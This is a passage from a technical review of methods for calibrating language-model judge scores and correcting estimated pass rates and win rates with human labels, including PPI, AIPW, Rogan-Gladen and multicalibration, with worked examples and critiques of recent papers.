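In words, a judge score at the 80th percentile of judge scores becomes the human score at the 80th percentile of human scores. Consider 100 answers with these scores:

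| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with this judge score | 10 | 30 | 40 | 15 | 5 |
| Answers with this human score | 5 | 10 | 25 | 40 | 20 |

The judge scored 80 answers at 3 or below, and people scored 80 answers at 4 or below, so a 3 from the judge becomes a 4. Similarly, 1 becomes 2, 2 becomes 3, and both 4 and 5 become 5.

Subasic and colleagues compared 17 methods on five data sets with human scores from 1 to 5, using GPT-5, Kimi K3, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-30B as judges. They kept 30% of the data for testing. The table gives medians for three of the methods. Mean absolute error is the average distance in points between the corrected and human scores. The change in spread error measures how much closer the correction brought the whole distribution of scores to the human one.

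| Method | Mean absolute error | Exact matches | Change in spread error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile matching | 0.53 | 55% | 28% lower |
| Isotonic regression | 0.57 | 57% | 9% higher |
| Platt scaling | 0.62 | 55% | 11% higher |

All three methods reduced the absolute error, by 31%, 26% and 20% respectively. But isotonic regression and Platt scaling reproduced the spread of human scores less well than the raw judge did, as expected of methods that predict averages. The median rank correlation with human scores was 0.494 both before and after correction.

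The comparison somewhat favours quantile matching. Isotonic regression minimizes squared error, for which the best prediction is the mean, but the study measured absolute error, for which the best prediction is the median. If people give three similar answers scores of 3, 5 and 5, predicting the median of 5 gives an average absolute error of 0.67, while predicting the mean of 4.33 gives 0.89. The paper is also inconsistent about how often its method came first, with 11 of 15 combinations of data set and measure in the text but 7 in the results table.

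A more basic problem is that quantile matching does not use the pairing between human scores and answers. Shuffling the human scores among the answers would not change the correction. A judge that scored at random would therefore get corrected scores that were distributed like the human scores but unrelated to quality. Isotonic regression fitted to many such scores would give every answer roughly the average human score, correctly showing that the judge's scores are unrelated to quality.

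The two methods suit different purposes. Quantile matching is suitable for describing the distribution of scores across many answers if the judge ranks them reasonably well. It does not ensure that answers with a corrected score of 4 have an average human score of 4, as calibration requires.

### How many labels are enough

A rough formula shows what flexibility costs. If the method has k parameters, the sample has n labels and people agree with a share r of the verdicts, the typical sampling error in a corrected confidence is about

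√(k · r(1 − r) / n)

For isotonic regression, k is the number of blocks. The table shows the error in percentage points when r is 0.75. The last column assumes eight blocks, although the actual number depends on the data and tends to grow with the sample size.

| Labels | Temperature | Platt | Beta | Isotonic, 8 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| 100 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| 200 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
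| 500 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

These figures leave out the error from using a curve of the wrong shape, which affects temperature scaling most and isotonic regression least. It is still useful to compare them with the error the correction is meant to remove. If a judge's confidence is off by 10 percentage points, Platt scaling will hardly help with 50 labels but should remove more than half of the error with 200. If the confidence is off by 25 points, even a rough correction helps a great deal.

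This may be why isotonic regression sometimes works with very few labels. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) tested it on five open models answering mathematics questions and found that 50 labelled answers were often enough, though the number depended on how difficult the questions were. A correction fitted on one data set or model didn't always work on another, and could transfer well in one direction but badly in the other. The labels came from an answer key and the models were assessing their own answers, so a judge with noisier human labels may need more than 50.

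For scores from 1 to 5, a small share of the labels also gives most of the improvement. Subasic and colleagues fitted their non-incremental methods, which include Platt scaling and isotonic regression, on growing shares of the available labels. Using all the labels instead of 10% reduced the absolute error by only 4.3%. The paper's totals imply roughly 600 to 1,700 labels for each judge and rating question, so 10% was about 60 to 170 labels.

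For methods that update after each label or batch of labels, stopping after 100 labels gave a typical error about 2% higher than using every label, and stopping after 200 gave practically the same error. These fixed limits did better than five rules meant to detect when the correction had stopped improving. One of those rules sometimes triggered far too early and sometimes never triggered.

These results are for predicted scores, and the differences are averages over many tasks and judges. They don't show that 100 labels are enough to estimate a 95% agreement rate at the top of a judge's confidence scale. Even if 20 of those labels are in the top range, one more or one fewer disagreement changes the estimated rate by 5 points.

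More labels can't make up for mixing different tasks. On BiGGen Bench, where each item has its own scoring instructions, no method came within 5% of the average error that the non-incremental methods reached across all the data sets, however many labels it used. Subasic and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each kind of rating, so each kind needs its own labels.

Where the task is uniform, a small labelled sample can make a cheap judge competitive. Averaged over the methods, correction reduced the difference in absolute error between GPT-OSS-20b and GPT-5 by 84%, to 0.023 points. Some of this reduction may come from compression, because corrected scores near the middle of the scale have similar errors whichever judge they come from. The reduction therefore doesn't show that the cheap judge has become as good as GPT-5 at telling answers apart.

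The formula and the measurements suggest starting with Platt scaling at around 100 to 200 labels, and with temperature scaling below that if the judge has no obvious lean. Isotonic regression is worth trying from several hundred labels, or earlier if the reliability diagram has a clear step or plateau. The developer should keep the more flexible method only if it has a lower Brier score or log loss on labels it was not fitted to.

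### Combining several judges

A developer with several judges has to decide how to combine them as well as how to correct them. The correction can come first, as in *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), which fits an isotonic map for each judge within each data set and then builds its jury from the corrected scores.

Another option is to fit the combination of judges' scores directly to the human labels. Logistic stacking extends Platt scaling by giving each judge's score its own weight, so seven judges need seven weights and one shift. The most flexible method is a joint table, which lists every possible pattern of verdicts and records how often the label was positive for each. Seven judges that each answer yes or no can produce 2⁷ = 128 patterns, so 300 labels average just over two per pattern, and some patterns will have none.

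*A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compared joint tables with simpler methods such as logistic stacking, using seven judges and four data sets. The simpler methods had lower squared error in 16 of 20 combinations of data set and number of labels. The difference was statistically significant at the 95% confidence level in 11 of these comparisons.

The table did better on artificial data where the label depended on six judges' verdicts in a combination that no weighted sum can represent. Its squared error fell from 0.224 to 0.061 as the labelled data grew to cover every pattern of verdicts. Real judges rarely seem to interact so strongly.

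Zhu and colleagues also point out that choosing the judges uses up labels. They divide the labelled sample into one part for ranking the judges, one for fitting each candidate combination and one for picking the best combination. Trying more combinations raises the chance that the chosen one did best on the last part by luck, so a developer with few labels should compare only a few simple combinations.

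Li argues against dropping weak judges. If the judges' errors are independent and their accuracies are known, a verdict for A should add ln(accuracy/(1 − accuracy)) to the log-odds for A, and a verdict for B should subtract it. Suppose a judge with 80% accuracy picks A, while judges with 70% and 30% accuracy both pick B. The log-odds for A are 1.39 − 0.85 + 0.85 = 1.39, or a probability of 0.80. Because the judge with 30% accuracy is usually wrong, its vote for B is evidence for A, and it is as informative as the vote from the judge with 70% accuracy. Li proves that under these conditions an extra judge can never worsen the best possible Brier score or log loss. Real judges' accuracies are uncertain and their errors overlap, so whether an extra judge helps depends on the data.

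Li's experiments would be the most direct evidence on both this question and the choice of correction method. Li used 38 to 174 judges on each of four benchmarks to compare temperature scaling, Platt scaling, beta calibration and isotonic regression. On JudgeBench, the held-out log loss was 0.545 for temperature scaling, 0.012 for Platt scaling, 0.016 for beta calibration with a penalty and 0.001 for isotonic regression. Li recommends beta calibration and reports that about 30 labels are enough for it to work.

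But these losses are implausibly low for a hard benchmark on which the judges' majority verdict was right only 70.4% of the time. They would make sense if Li always coded the correct answer as 1. A correction could then score almost perfectly by predicting 1 for every pair, without learning anything about the judges. Li limits probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999, and a constant prediction of 0.999 would have a log loss of 0.001, the same as isotonic regression has on all four benchmarks.

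The accuracy figures also fit the explanation that the label is always 1. After beta calibration, the accuracy of the majority vote on JudgeBench rose from 70.4% to 100%. An increasing function of the vote share can easily produce this rise if the label is always 1, but if the correct answer is sometimes A and sometimes B, it can do so only when the votes already separate the two cases perfectly. Li attributes the isotonic results to overfitting, but overfitting should raise the loss on held-out pairs, not reduce it almost to zero.

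The Platt results in another of Li's tests point to a separate fault. With 150 labels from JudgeBench, the log loss was 1.230, the same as with 20. Platt scaling can set a and b to zero, which predicts 0.5 every time and gives a log loss of 0.693. A working fit with 150 labels should not do much worse than that.

Li also ran a check with random labels, which gave a log loss of 0.70 to 0.75, as expected. This check doesn't rule out the simple explanation, because random labels include both 0s and 1s however the real labels were coded. Li never states how the real labels were coded, and nothing else in the paper rules out that explanation. The paper's figures therefore can't support preferring beta calibration, keeping every judge, or stopping at 30 labels.

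## Using calibrated scores to correct an estimated average

A developer often needs an average over many items, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that people would judge acceptable or the share of comparisons it would win. Human labels on a few hundred random items give an unbiased estimate with a wide error bar. A judge can score every item, but its average may be off by far more than its error bar. Several estimators use the labelled sample to correct the judge's average. The correction removes the judge's bias even if its scores are badly calibrated, but calibrating them first narrows the error bar.

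Let Y be the human label, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Let q be the judge's probability of a pass, which is not the same as its confidence in its verdict. For a win rate, Y is 1 when people prefer chatbot A, and q is the judge's probability that they do.

Suppose a developer has 2,000 answers and people label 200 of them, chosen at random. The judge scores all 2,000 but only ever uses three scores:

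| Judge's score | Share of answers | Share that people pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 30% | 25% |
| 0.80 | 30% | 55% |
| 0.98 | 40% | 90% |

The true pass rate is 0.3 · 0.25 + 0.3 · 0.55 + 0.4 · 0.90 = 0.60.

### The naive average

The naive estimate is the average of the judge's scores, which is 0.647. With 2,000 scores, its standard error is about 0.009, so a 95% interval runs from 0.63 to 0.66 and excludes the true value. Judging more answers would shrink the interval around the wrong value. Counting every score above 0.5 as a pass gives a worse estimate here, 0.70.

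The bias from counting verdicts changes with the true pass rate θ. If the judge passes a share s of the answers that people pass and a share α of those that people fail, it passes

p = sθ + α(1 − θ)

of all answers, the same formula as for annotators who make mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of s = 0.9 and α = 0.3. This judge overestimates any pass rate below 0.75 and underestimates any above it. Two chatbots with true pass rates of 0.40 and 0.80 would appear to have 0.54 and 0.78, so the judge would hide 40% of the difference between them.

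### The residual correction

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) adds the judge's average error on the labelled sample:

PPI estimate = (average of q over unlabelled items) + (average of Y − q over labelled items)

The differences Y − q are called residuals. In the example they average −0.047 over many samples, and 0.647 − 0.047 = 0.600.

The correction works because the average of q appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so in expectation it cancels and leaves the average of Y. This is true for any fixed scores, including ones that a random number generator produced. It does require the labelled items to be a random sample of the items in the average. (If some items were more likely to be labelled, their residuals need smaller weights.)

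An older estimator from the statistics of missing data, augmented inverse-probability weighting (AIPW), differs only in averaging q over all the items, including the labelled ones. With n labelled items, N unlabelled ones and a labelled fraction r = n/(n + N),

AIPW estimate = (1/(n + N)) · [Σ q over all items + (1/r) · Σ (Y − q) over labelled items]

The name comes from the factor 1/r, the inverse of the probability that an item was labelled.

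van der Laan and van der Laan show that PPI equals AIPW with every score multiplied by 1/(1 − r), or 1.11 in the example. If the scores are already right, this stretches them too far, so AIPW is the better default for scores meant as probabilities. The difference becomes negligible when only a tiny fraction of the items have labels.

### How calibration shortens the error bar

To find the variance of the AIPW estimate, one can rearrange it into two averages over separate items:

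(average of Y − (1 − r)q over labelled items) + (1 − r) · (average of q over unlabelled items)

The two averages are independent, so their variances add. Multiplying the total by n, and using n/N = r/(1 − r), gives

V(q) = Var(Y − (1 − r)q) + r(1 − r) Var(q)

Expanding the first term and collecting the pieces gives the more useful form

V(q) = r Var(Y) + (1 − r) Var(Y − q)

The standard error is √(V(q)/n). When q = 0, V(q)/n equals Var(Y)/n, the variance from using the labels alone. The judge can reduce only the second term, and does so when the residuals vary less than the labels.

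Adding a constant to every score leaves V(q) unchanged, so a judge whose scores are all 0.2 too high gives just as precise a corrected average as one without that bias. Miscalibration reduces precision when the error differs from one score to another. In the example, the judge's bottom score is 0.20 too low, its middle score is 0.25 too high and its top score is 0.08 too high.

Replacing each judge score with the true pass rate for that score gives the smallest residual variance of any function of the score. Recalibration estimates these pass rates. Here the variance of the labels is 0.24, and the residual variance is 0.198 with the raw scores, 0.176 after the best straight-line correction and 0.1665 with the true pass rates.

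The table gives the resulting standard errors and the number of human labels needed for the same precision without a judge. It also shows the estimates from one unlucky sample, in which the numbers of labelled answers at the three scores are 50, 60 and 90 instead of the expected 60, 60 and 80. People pass 13, 33 and 81 of these answers. Among all 2,000 answers, the three scores have their usual shares.

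| Method | Estimate in this sample | Standard error | Equivalent number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0.635 | 0.0346 | 200 |
| PPI, raw scores | 0.583 | 0.0328 | 223 |
| AIPW, raw scores | 0.589 | 0.0318 | 238 |
| AIPW, linear calibration | 0.605 | 0.0302 | 263 |
| AIPW, full calibration | 0.603 | 0.0295 | 276 |

The labels alone give too high an estimate because the labelled sample contains too many answers with high scores. The judge's scores average 0.694 on the labelled answers and 0.647 on all of them. AIPW with the raw scores subtracts the whole difference of 0.047, which is too much, because the pass rates range only from 0.25 to 0.90 while the scores range from 0.05 to 0.98. With linear calibration, a difference of 1 in score corresponds to a difference of about 0.64 in pass rate, so the correction subtracts 0.030. Full calibration weights the pass rate at each score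 by that score's share of all the answers, which gives 0.3 · 0.26 + 0.3 · 0.55 + 0.4 · 0.90 = 0.603.

The standard errors for the two calibrated methods are calculated as if the best line or curve were known. Estimating it from the same 200 labels adds less than 1% to them when there are only three different scores. The increase is larger when isotonic regression fits many different scores with few labels.

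Judging an unlimited number of unlabelled answers would only reduce the standard error after full calibration from 0.0295 to 0.0289. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty would come from the residuals on the labelled answers, so reducing it requires more labels or a judge that predicts them better. With unlimited judging and linear calibration, the variance is Var(Y)(1 − ρ²)/n, where n is the number of labels and ρ is the correlation between scores and labels. Halving the number of labels needed, compared with using labels alone, requires a correlation of about 0.71, while the judge in the example has a correlation of 0.51.

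Uncalibrated scores can also make the estimate less precise than the labels alone. By the formula, AIPW improves precision only if Var(q) is less than twice the covariance of Y and q. Equivalently, the best-fitting line for predicting labels from scores must have a slope above one half.

### PPI++ and calibrated PPI

PPI++ protects against such losses by choosing how much weight to give the judge:

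PPI++ estimate = (average of Y over labelled items) + λ · (average of q over unlabelled items − average of q over labelled items)

Setting λ = 0 gives the estimate from the labels alone, and λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI. The method uses the λ with the lowest estimated variance. In the example, the best value is 0.57, which is the slope of the best-fit line, 0.63, times the unlabelled fraction, 0.9.

Calibrated PPI, introduced by van der Laan and van der Laan, fits a correction on the labelled sample and then averages the corrected scores over all the items. Linear, isotonic and Platt corrections all make the average corrected score on the labelled sample equal the average label, so the residuals sum to zero and the method needs no separate residual term.

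Van der Laan and van der Laan prove that PPI++ and linear calibration are equivalent to first order, meaning that the difference between their estimates becomes negligible compared with the standard error as the labelled sample grows. The line's intercept has no effect on V(q), so only the slope matters, and both methods estimate the same one. Their estimates differ by the gap between the fitted slopes times the chance difference in average score between the labelled and unlabelled items. Both factors shrink with more labels, so their product shrinks faster than the standard error.

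*Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) proves that transforming the scores can improve on PPI++ only if the average label isn't a straight-line function of the score. The largest possible gain is proportional to how much more of the label variance the best curve explains than the best line. In the example, the best curve explains 31% and the best line 27%, so full calibration lowers the standard error only from 0.0302 to 0.0295.

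Van der Laan and van der Laan prove that, with enough labels, isotonic calibration gives an estimate at least as precise as AIPW with any other non-decreasing function of the score. That includes the raw scores, PPI, and PPI++ with a non-negative λ. The usual confidence interval is valid even though the same labels are used to fit the curve and estimate the average. Replacing each fitted value with the true average label of the items that share it would not improve precision further, to first order.

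These statements are about large samples, and they apply to PPI++ only when λ can take any value. The official package, ppi_py, keeps λ between 0 and 1, which makes a difference when a judge's scores are too bunched together and need stretching. In a simulation with such scores and 16 unlabelled items for each labelled one, the typical error averaged 0.0208 with the official PPI++ and 0.0196 with either linear calibration or PPI++ without the limit.

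### What calibration gained in experiments

In the same simulation, calibration was modestly more accurate than PPI. With 400 labels and 6,400 unlabelled items, the typical error was 0.0164 to 0.0166 for linear, isotonic and smooth-curve calibration, 0.0172 for PPI, and 0.0175 for AIPW with raw scores. The smoothness or shape of the correction made almost no difference, although the simulated miscalibration was strongly curved.

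Van der Laan and van der Laan also tested the estimators on PPE, a public benchmark for reward models. One part contains human preferences between chatbots' answers, which they used to estimate each chatbot's win rate. The other part pairs right and wrong answers to questions from benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA, with answer keys in place of human labels. The researchers hid most of the labels, estimated each average from the rest, and repeated this 200 times.

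With 100 human preference labels, using the raw scores gave a mean squared error of 0.495 for PPI and 0.440 for AIPW, compared with 0.0014 for the labels alone. An error of 0.495 corresponds to missing a win rate by about 0.7. Such a large error is possible only because some reward models, notably Skywork and Athene, give scores on a much wider scale than 0 to 1. The residual correction still removes the bias, but the residuals vary so much that the estimate is too noisy to be useful.

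Calibration removed the harm caused by the uncalibrated scores, but the calibrated scores added very little to the human labels. The table gives the share of human labels that each method saved.

| Method | Human preferences, 100 labels | Human preferences, 400 labels | Answer keys, 100 labels | Answer keys, 400 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPI++ (official version) | 2.7% | 2.5% | 7.0% | 8.3% |
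| Linear calibration | 3.1% | 2.8% | 10.1% | 10.5% |
| Platt scaling | not reported | not reported | 10.2% | 10.5% |
| Isotonic regression | 2.4% | 2.6% | 8.9% | 8.9% |

A saving of 3.1% means that 100 labels gave an estimate about as precise as 103 would otherwise have given. The true savings were probably a little smaller, since van der Laan and van der Laan counted negative savings as zero before averaging. Isotonic regression never beat linear calibration, despite its stronger guarantee. Either the true curves were close to straight lines or there were too few labels to estimate their bends.

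The results for ranking eight chatbots by win rate were similar. With 400 labels, the rank correlation with the true order was 0.941 after linear calibration, 0.940 with the labels alone and 0.579 with PPI. With 25 labels, the labels alone did slightly better than linear calibration (0.606 against 0.599).

A saving of 3% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2 between scores and preferences, compared with 0.51 in the worked example. People's preferences vary, which limits how well any score can predict them. A strong judge could save much more on a task with clearer answers. Before paying for thousands of judge calls, a developer can estimate the correlation from the labelled items and check whether the likely saving is worth the cost.

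### Why a yes/no verdict needs no curve

If the judge gives only a pass or fail verdict, q is either 1 or 0. A correction then has to match only two human pass rates, one for the answers the judge passed and one for those it failed, and a straight line can fit both exactly. In the worked example, when the scores are cut at 0.5, people pass 75% of the answers the judge passes and 25% of those it fails. Linear calibration and isotonic regression both turn the verdicts into 0.75 and 0.25. Since PPI++ is equivalent to linear calibration, isotonic regression can't improve on it in this case.

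Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion from the theory of efficient estimation in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They prove that, for yes/no verdicts and a large random labelled sample, PPI++ with the best λ has the lowest variance that any well-behaved estimator can achieve without further assumptions. In the example, its standard error is 0.0310, equivalent to 249 labels. This is better than AIPW with the judge's raw scores (0.0318) because PPI++ puts the verdicts on the right scale, even though they contain less information than the scores. Fully calibrating the scores lowers the standard error further, to 0.0295, so the scores are worth keeping if a developer plans to calibrate them.

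Ordinary PPI does badly with the same verdicts. Its standard error is 0.0363, which is worse than ignoring the judge.

A curve has an advantage again when there are three or more possible scores. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, items the judge rated 1 had an average true quality of 1, items rated 2 had an average of 2, and items rated 3 had an average that was varied from 3 to 9. When that average was 3, the relation between rating and quality was a straight line, and all the corrected methods gave intervals of the same width. As it rose, methods that estimated a separate average for each rating, or fitted a smooth curve, gave narrower intervals than PPI++.

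### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Another way to correct yes/no verdicts is to estimate the judge's two error rates and undo their effect. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Solving the formula for p gives

θ = (p − α) / (s − α)

The developer calculates p from the unlabelled items, and s and α from the labelled sample. In the worked example, the judge passes 70% of all answers (p), 87.5% of the answers that people pass (s) and 43.75% of the answers that people fail (α), so θ = (0.70 − 0.4375)/(0.875 − 0.4375) = 0.60.

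The correction is right on average in large samples but very imprecise. If n₁ labelled answers are ones that people passed and n₀ are ones they failed, its variance is approximately

[p(1 − p)/N + θ² s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − θ)² α(1 − α)/n₀] / (s − α)²

With 120 passes and 80 fails, the standard error is about 0.070, twice that of the labels alone. The 200 labels therefore give the same precision as 49 labels used alone. In the unlucky sample from the first table, the estimate is 0.498.

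Part of the problem is that the method divides by s − α, or 0.4375, which more than doubles every error in the numerator. This amplification grows as the judge gets closer to guessing. The method also uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and leaves out the direct evidence that people passed about 60% of a random sample.

Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has a lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction when the labelled sample is random and the judge is better than chance but imperfect. In their simulations with 2,000 items and 20, 100 or 200 labels, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than PPI intervals. For a judge that was right 60% of the time, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

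They then used real votes from Chatbot Arena on three pairs of chatbots, each including Claude Opus 4, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Each pair had 414 to 494 comparisons, and a random 10% of them served as the labelled sample. Over 1,000 random splits, the naive method's 90% intervals never contained the true win rate for at least three of the six combinations of judge and pair. PPI++ intervals contained it about 90% of the time and were 0.27 to 0.30 wide. PPI intervals were 0.35 to 0.44 wide, and Rogan-Gladen intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which at the upper end covers almost every possible win rate.

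Those results show that PPI++ is the best of the corrections tested, but they don't show that the judges helped, because the comparison doesn't include an estimate from the human labels alone. With 41 to 49 labels, an ordinary 90% interval for a win rate near one half is about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, narrower than the reported PPI++ intervals. The judges were weak, with s − α between 0.14 and 0.46, so they could hardly have improved the estimate much.

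### The case for Rogan-Gladen, and the replies

Lee and colleagues recommend the Rogan-Gladen correction because it can work when the labelled sample isn't representative. People often build labelled sets to contain similar numbers of good and bad answers, or reuse them from an earlier project. PPI and calibration then fail, but Rogan-Gladen stays valid if the judge's error rates, s and α, are the same in the labelled set as in the set whose average is being estimated.

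If people would pass 75% of the labelled answers but only 50% of the unlabelled ones, the judge with s = 0.9 and α = 0.3 passes 75% of the labelled answers and 60% of the unlabelled ones. Its average error on the labelled sample is zero, so PPI leaves the estimate at 0.60. People pass 90% of the labelled answers that the judge passes and 30% of those it fails, so calibration gives a worse estimate of 0.6 · 0.9 + 0.4 · 0.3 = 0.66. Rogan-Gladen gives the correct value, (0.6 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3) = 0.50.

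Lee and colleagues' argument is consistent with Chen and colleagues' proof, because the proof compares variances when the labelled sample is random, while the argument concerns bias from non-random samples. A developer who can choose which answers people label should draw them at random and use PPI++. Rogan-Gladen is worth considering when the labels already exist and come from a different mix of answers than the one being evaluated.

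Even then, the method is only worth using if the judge is accurate enough. Lee and colleagues work out when Rogan-Gladen gives a more precise estimate than labelling the same number of target answers directly. Suppose judging is free and the judge is right with the same probability a on good and bad answers. With n labels and a true pass rate of θ, the variance is a(1 − a)/((2a − 1)²n) for Rogan-Gladen and θ(1 − θ)/n for direct labelling. At 90% accuracy, Rogan-Gladen has the lower variance for pass rates between 0.17 and 0.83. Below about 85% accuracy, it never does. PPI++ has no such threshold in large samples, because it can set λ to zero.

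Lee and colleagues also tested their method on Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini judging answers from six older chatbots. The method reduced the bias for all six, and its 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of runs. But they split the data at random, so the test doesn't show that the judge's error rates stay the same when the mix of answers changes, and their argument depends on that assumption.

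If s and α depend only on the judge, a developer can label one chatbot's answers and use the resulting error rates for every other chatbot, which saves a lot of labelling. But the judge may miss one chatbot's mistakes more often than another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when error rates differ between chatbots.

Suppose two chatbots both have a true pass rate of 0.60, and the judge passes 80% of the good answers from each. It passes 40% of the bad answers from chatbot A and 50% of those from B, perhaps because B's mistakes sound more convincing. The judge therefore reports pass rates of 0.64 for A and 0.68 for B. Correcting both with the error rates measured on A gives 0.60 for A and (0.68 − 0.40)/(0.80 − 0.40) = 0.70 for B, which widens the false difference from 0.04 to 0.10. In Fiedler's simulations, a large enough change in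 the judge's quality between chatbots made the corrected comparison more biased than the uncorrected one.

Fiedler also found such failures in real answers when comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with an answer key. The table shows the estimated difference in accuracy on biology questions, with Mistral Large as the judge. The true difference was 0.048 in Gemma's favour.

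| Method | Estimated difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared labels | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels | −0.002 | −0.635 to 0.528 |
| PPI++, separate labels | 0.149 | 0.059 to 0.237 |
| PPI++, twice as many labels | 0.142 | 0.090 to 0.195 |

Sharing the labels gave a confident conclusion in the wrong direction. The judge's quality, measured as s − α, was 0.382 on Qwen's answers but only 0.094 on Gemma's, so its error rates were not equal. On mathematics questions, the shared correction also produced a clear difference between two models with almost equal accuracy, even though the judge's quality didn't differ significantly between them. A check for equal quality can therefore rule out sharing labels but can't prove that it's safe.

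In biology, PPI++ got the direction of the difference right, but three of its four intervals across the two judges missed the true value. Fiedler links this to the judges' poor quality. That alone shouldn't bias PPI++, because a useless judge only makes it rely more on the labels. Chance is also an unconvincing explanation, given how far off the interval with twice as many labels is. A mismatch between the labelled and test questions, or a bootstrap that understates the uncertainty, would explain the results better. The four intervals use the same questions and overlapping labels, so the three misses aren't independent.

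Fiedler recommends publishing s, α and s − α for each chatbot, with confidence intervals, alongside any corrected comparison. This requires labeling some of every chatbot's answers, so sharing saves fewer labels.

### Small labelled samples

With only a few dozen labels, intervals from these methods can be too narrow. Their width is calculated from the residuals on the labelled sample, and fitting λ or a calibration curve to that same sample makes those residuals smaller than they would be on new items.

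Van der Laan and van der Laan measured the effect in simulations. With 20 labels, 95% intervals after isotonic calibration contained the true average only 81% to 87% of the time. A leave-one-out version, in which the residual for each item comes from a curve fitted without that item, raised this to between 90.5% and 92.5%. It is also exactly unbiased, unlike the ordinary version. But its intervals were wider, and for isotonic calibration its typical error was larger in 13 of the 14 settings tested. Leave-one-out fitting is therefore more useful for improving interval coverage than for making the estimate more accurate.

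Even with more labels, the calibrated methods fell slightly short of 95% coverage. In the earlier simulation, which used 400 labels, their coverage was between 91% and 93%.

PPI++ has a similar problem because it chooses λ from the labels. Emmenegger and colleagues found that its coverage fell when they used only about 20 to 40 labels, and that fixing λ at 1 improved coverage. Fixing λ is safe only if the scores are already on roughly the right scale. A developer can also choose λ on one part of the labelled sample and calculate the residuals on another, though this leaves fewer labels for each step.

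In Chen and colleagues' simulations, Rogan-Gladen intervals tended to be too wide when there were few labels and the judge was weak, so they contained the truth more often than intended. The estimate was also noticeably biased with about 20 labels, because it divides by s − α, and small errors in that denominator have a large and lopsided effect.

Emmenegger and colleagues propose fitting each task's curve with isotonic regression on the labels from all the other related tasks, and using the task's own labels only for the residual correction. If the other tasks differ from this one, the curve fits poorly and the interval is wider, but the correction still removes the bias. With PPI++, the borrowed curve must also be nonlinear to help in large samples, because PPI++ already estimates its own slope and gains nothing from a slope and intercept learned on other tasks.

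They used the method to measure whether three chatbots gave substantively different answers to election questions when users mentioned their race or party. Each of the 72 comparisons had 186 pairs of answers. Five people rated the similarity of each of 40 pairs per comparison, for 14,400 ratings in all, and gpt-5-mini scored all the pairs. The borrowed curves gave narrower intervals than standard PPI, with λ fixed at 1.

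Narrower intervals are an improvement only if they still contain the true value as often as they should. Emmenegger and colleagues had too few human ratings to check this, so they tested it with labels from gpt-5-mini instead, using gpt-4o-mini as the judge. The borrowed curves also gave lower errors than PPI++ in this test, and coverage improved when λ was fixed. The size of the gain may differ with human labels, because two models from the same company may be related in a simpler way than a model and a group of people.

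For a single task with fewer than about 50 labels, the safest choice is to report the average of the human labels with an interval designed for small samples. Adding a judge whose scores have a typical correlation with the human labels would shorten that interval only slightly, and the evidence on coverage suggests that some of the apparent gain in precision would be false. With 100 or more labels, PPI++ or linear calibration is a reasonable default, and isotonic calibration is worth trying under the same conditions as for individual verdicts.

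## When a correction fails for some groups or systems

A correction that is right on average can still be wrong for particular kinds of answers. These errors matter most when a developer compares two systems that write different kinds of answers, because the errors can make the worse system score higher.

Suppose people label 200 long answers and 200 short ones, and the judge's corrected scores take only two values. As before, a score is the probability that people pass the answer.

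| Corrected score | Long answers passed | Short answers passed | All answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 84 of 120 (70%) | 76 of 80 (95%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| 0.5 | 28 of 80 (35%) | 72 of 120 (60%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |

The last column matches the scores exactly, so the ECE is zero. But long answers have an average score of 0.68, and people pass only 56% of them. Short answers have an average score of 0.62, and people pass 74% of them.

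Suppose 90% of a verbose system's answers are long, compared with 10% of a terse system's, and the answers are otherwise like those in the sample.

| System | Average corrected score | Share that people pass |
|---|---|---|
| Verbose | 0.674 | 0.578 |
| Terse | 0.626 | 0.722 |

The corrected scores put the verbose system 5 percentage points ahead, when it is really 14 points behind. Judging more answers would only narrow the error bars around the wrong result. Adding the average residual from the 400 labels, as PPI and AIPW do, wouldn't help either, because that average is zero.

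Fitting separate curves for long and short answers fixes the problem. It also improves discrimination, which a single increasing curve can't do. The AUROC rises from 0.66 to 0.73 because a short answer and a long one that were both scored 0.8 can now get different corrected scores.

Fitting a separate curve for each combination of attributes quickly becomes impractical as the number of attributes grows. In a pairwise comparison, an answer can come first or second, and it can be longer than the other, shorter or the same length. Either answer, both or neither may come from the judge's own model family. That makes 2 · 3 · 4 = 24 combinations, with about 17 labels for each.

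### Multicalibration

Multicalibration requires scores to be calibrated within each of many groups, which may overlap. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in 2018. *A CaLLM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026), which applies it to language-model judges, states the condition for every group g and every band I of scores:

|E[(Y − q) · 1(item in g, q in I)]| ≤ α · √E[1(item in g) · q(1 − q)]

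E is the average over all items, and 1(…) equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The left side is the average residual in one group and band, multiplied by the share of all items that fall there. The square root allows for sampling noise, and α sets how much error is acceptable.

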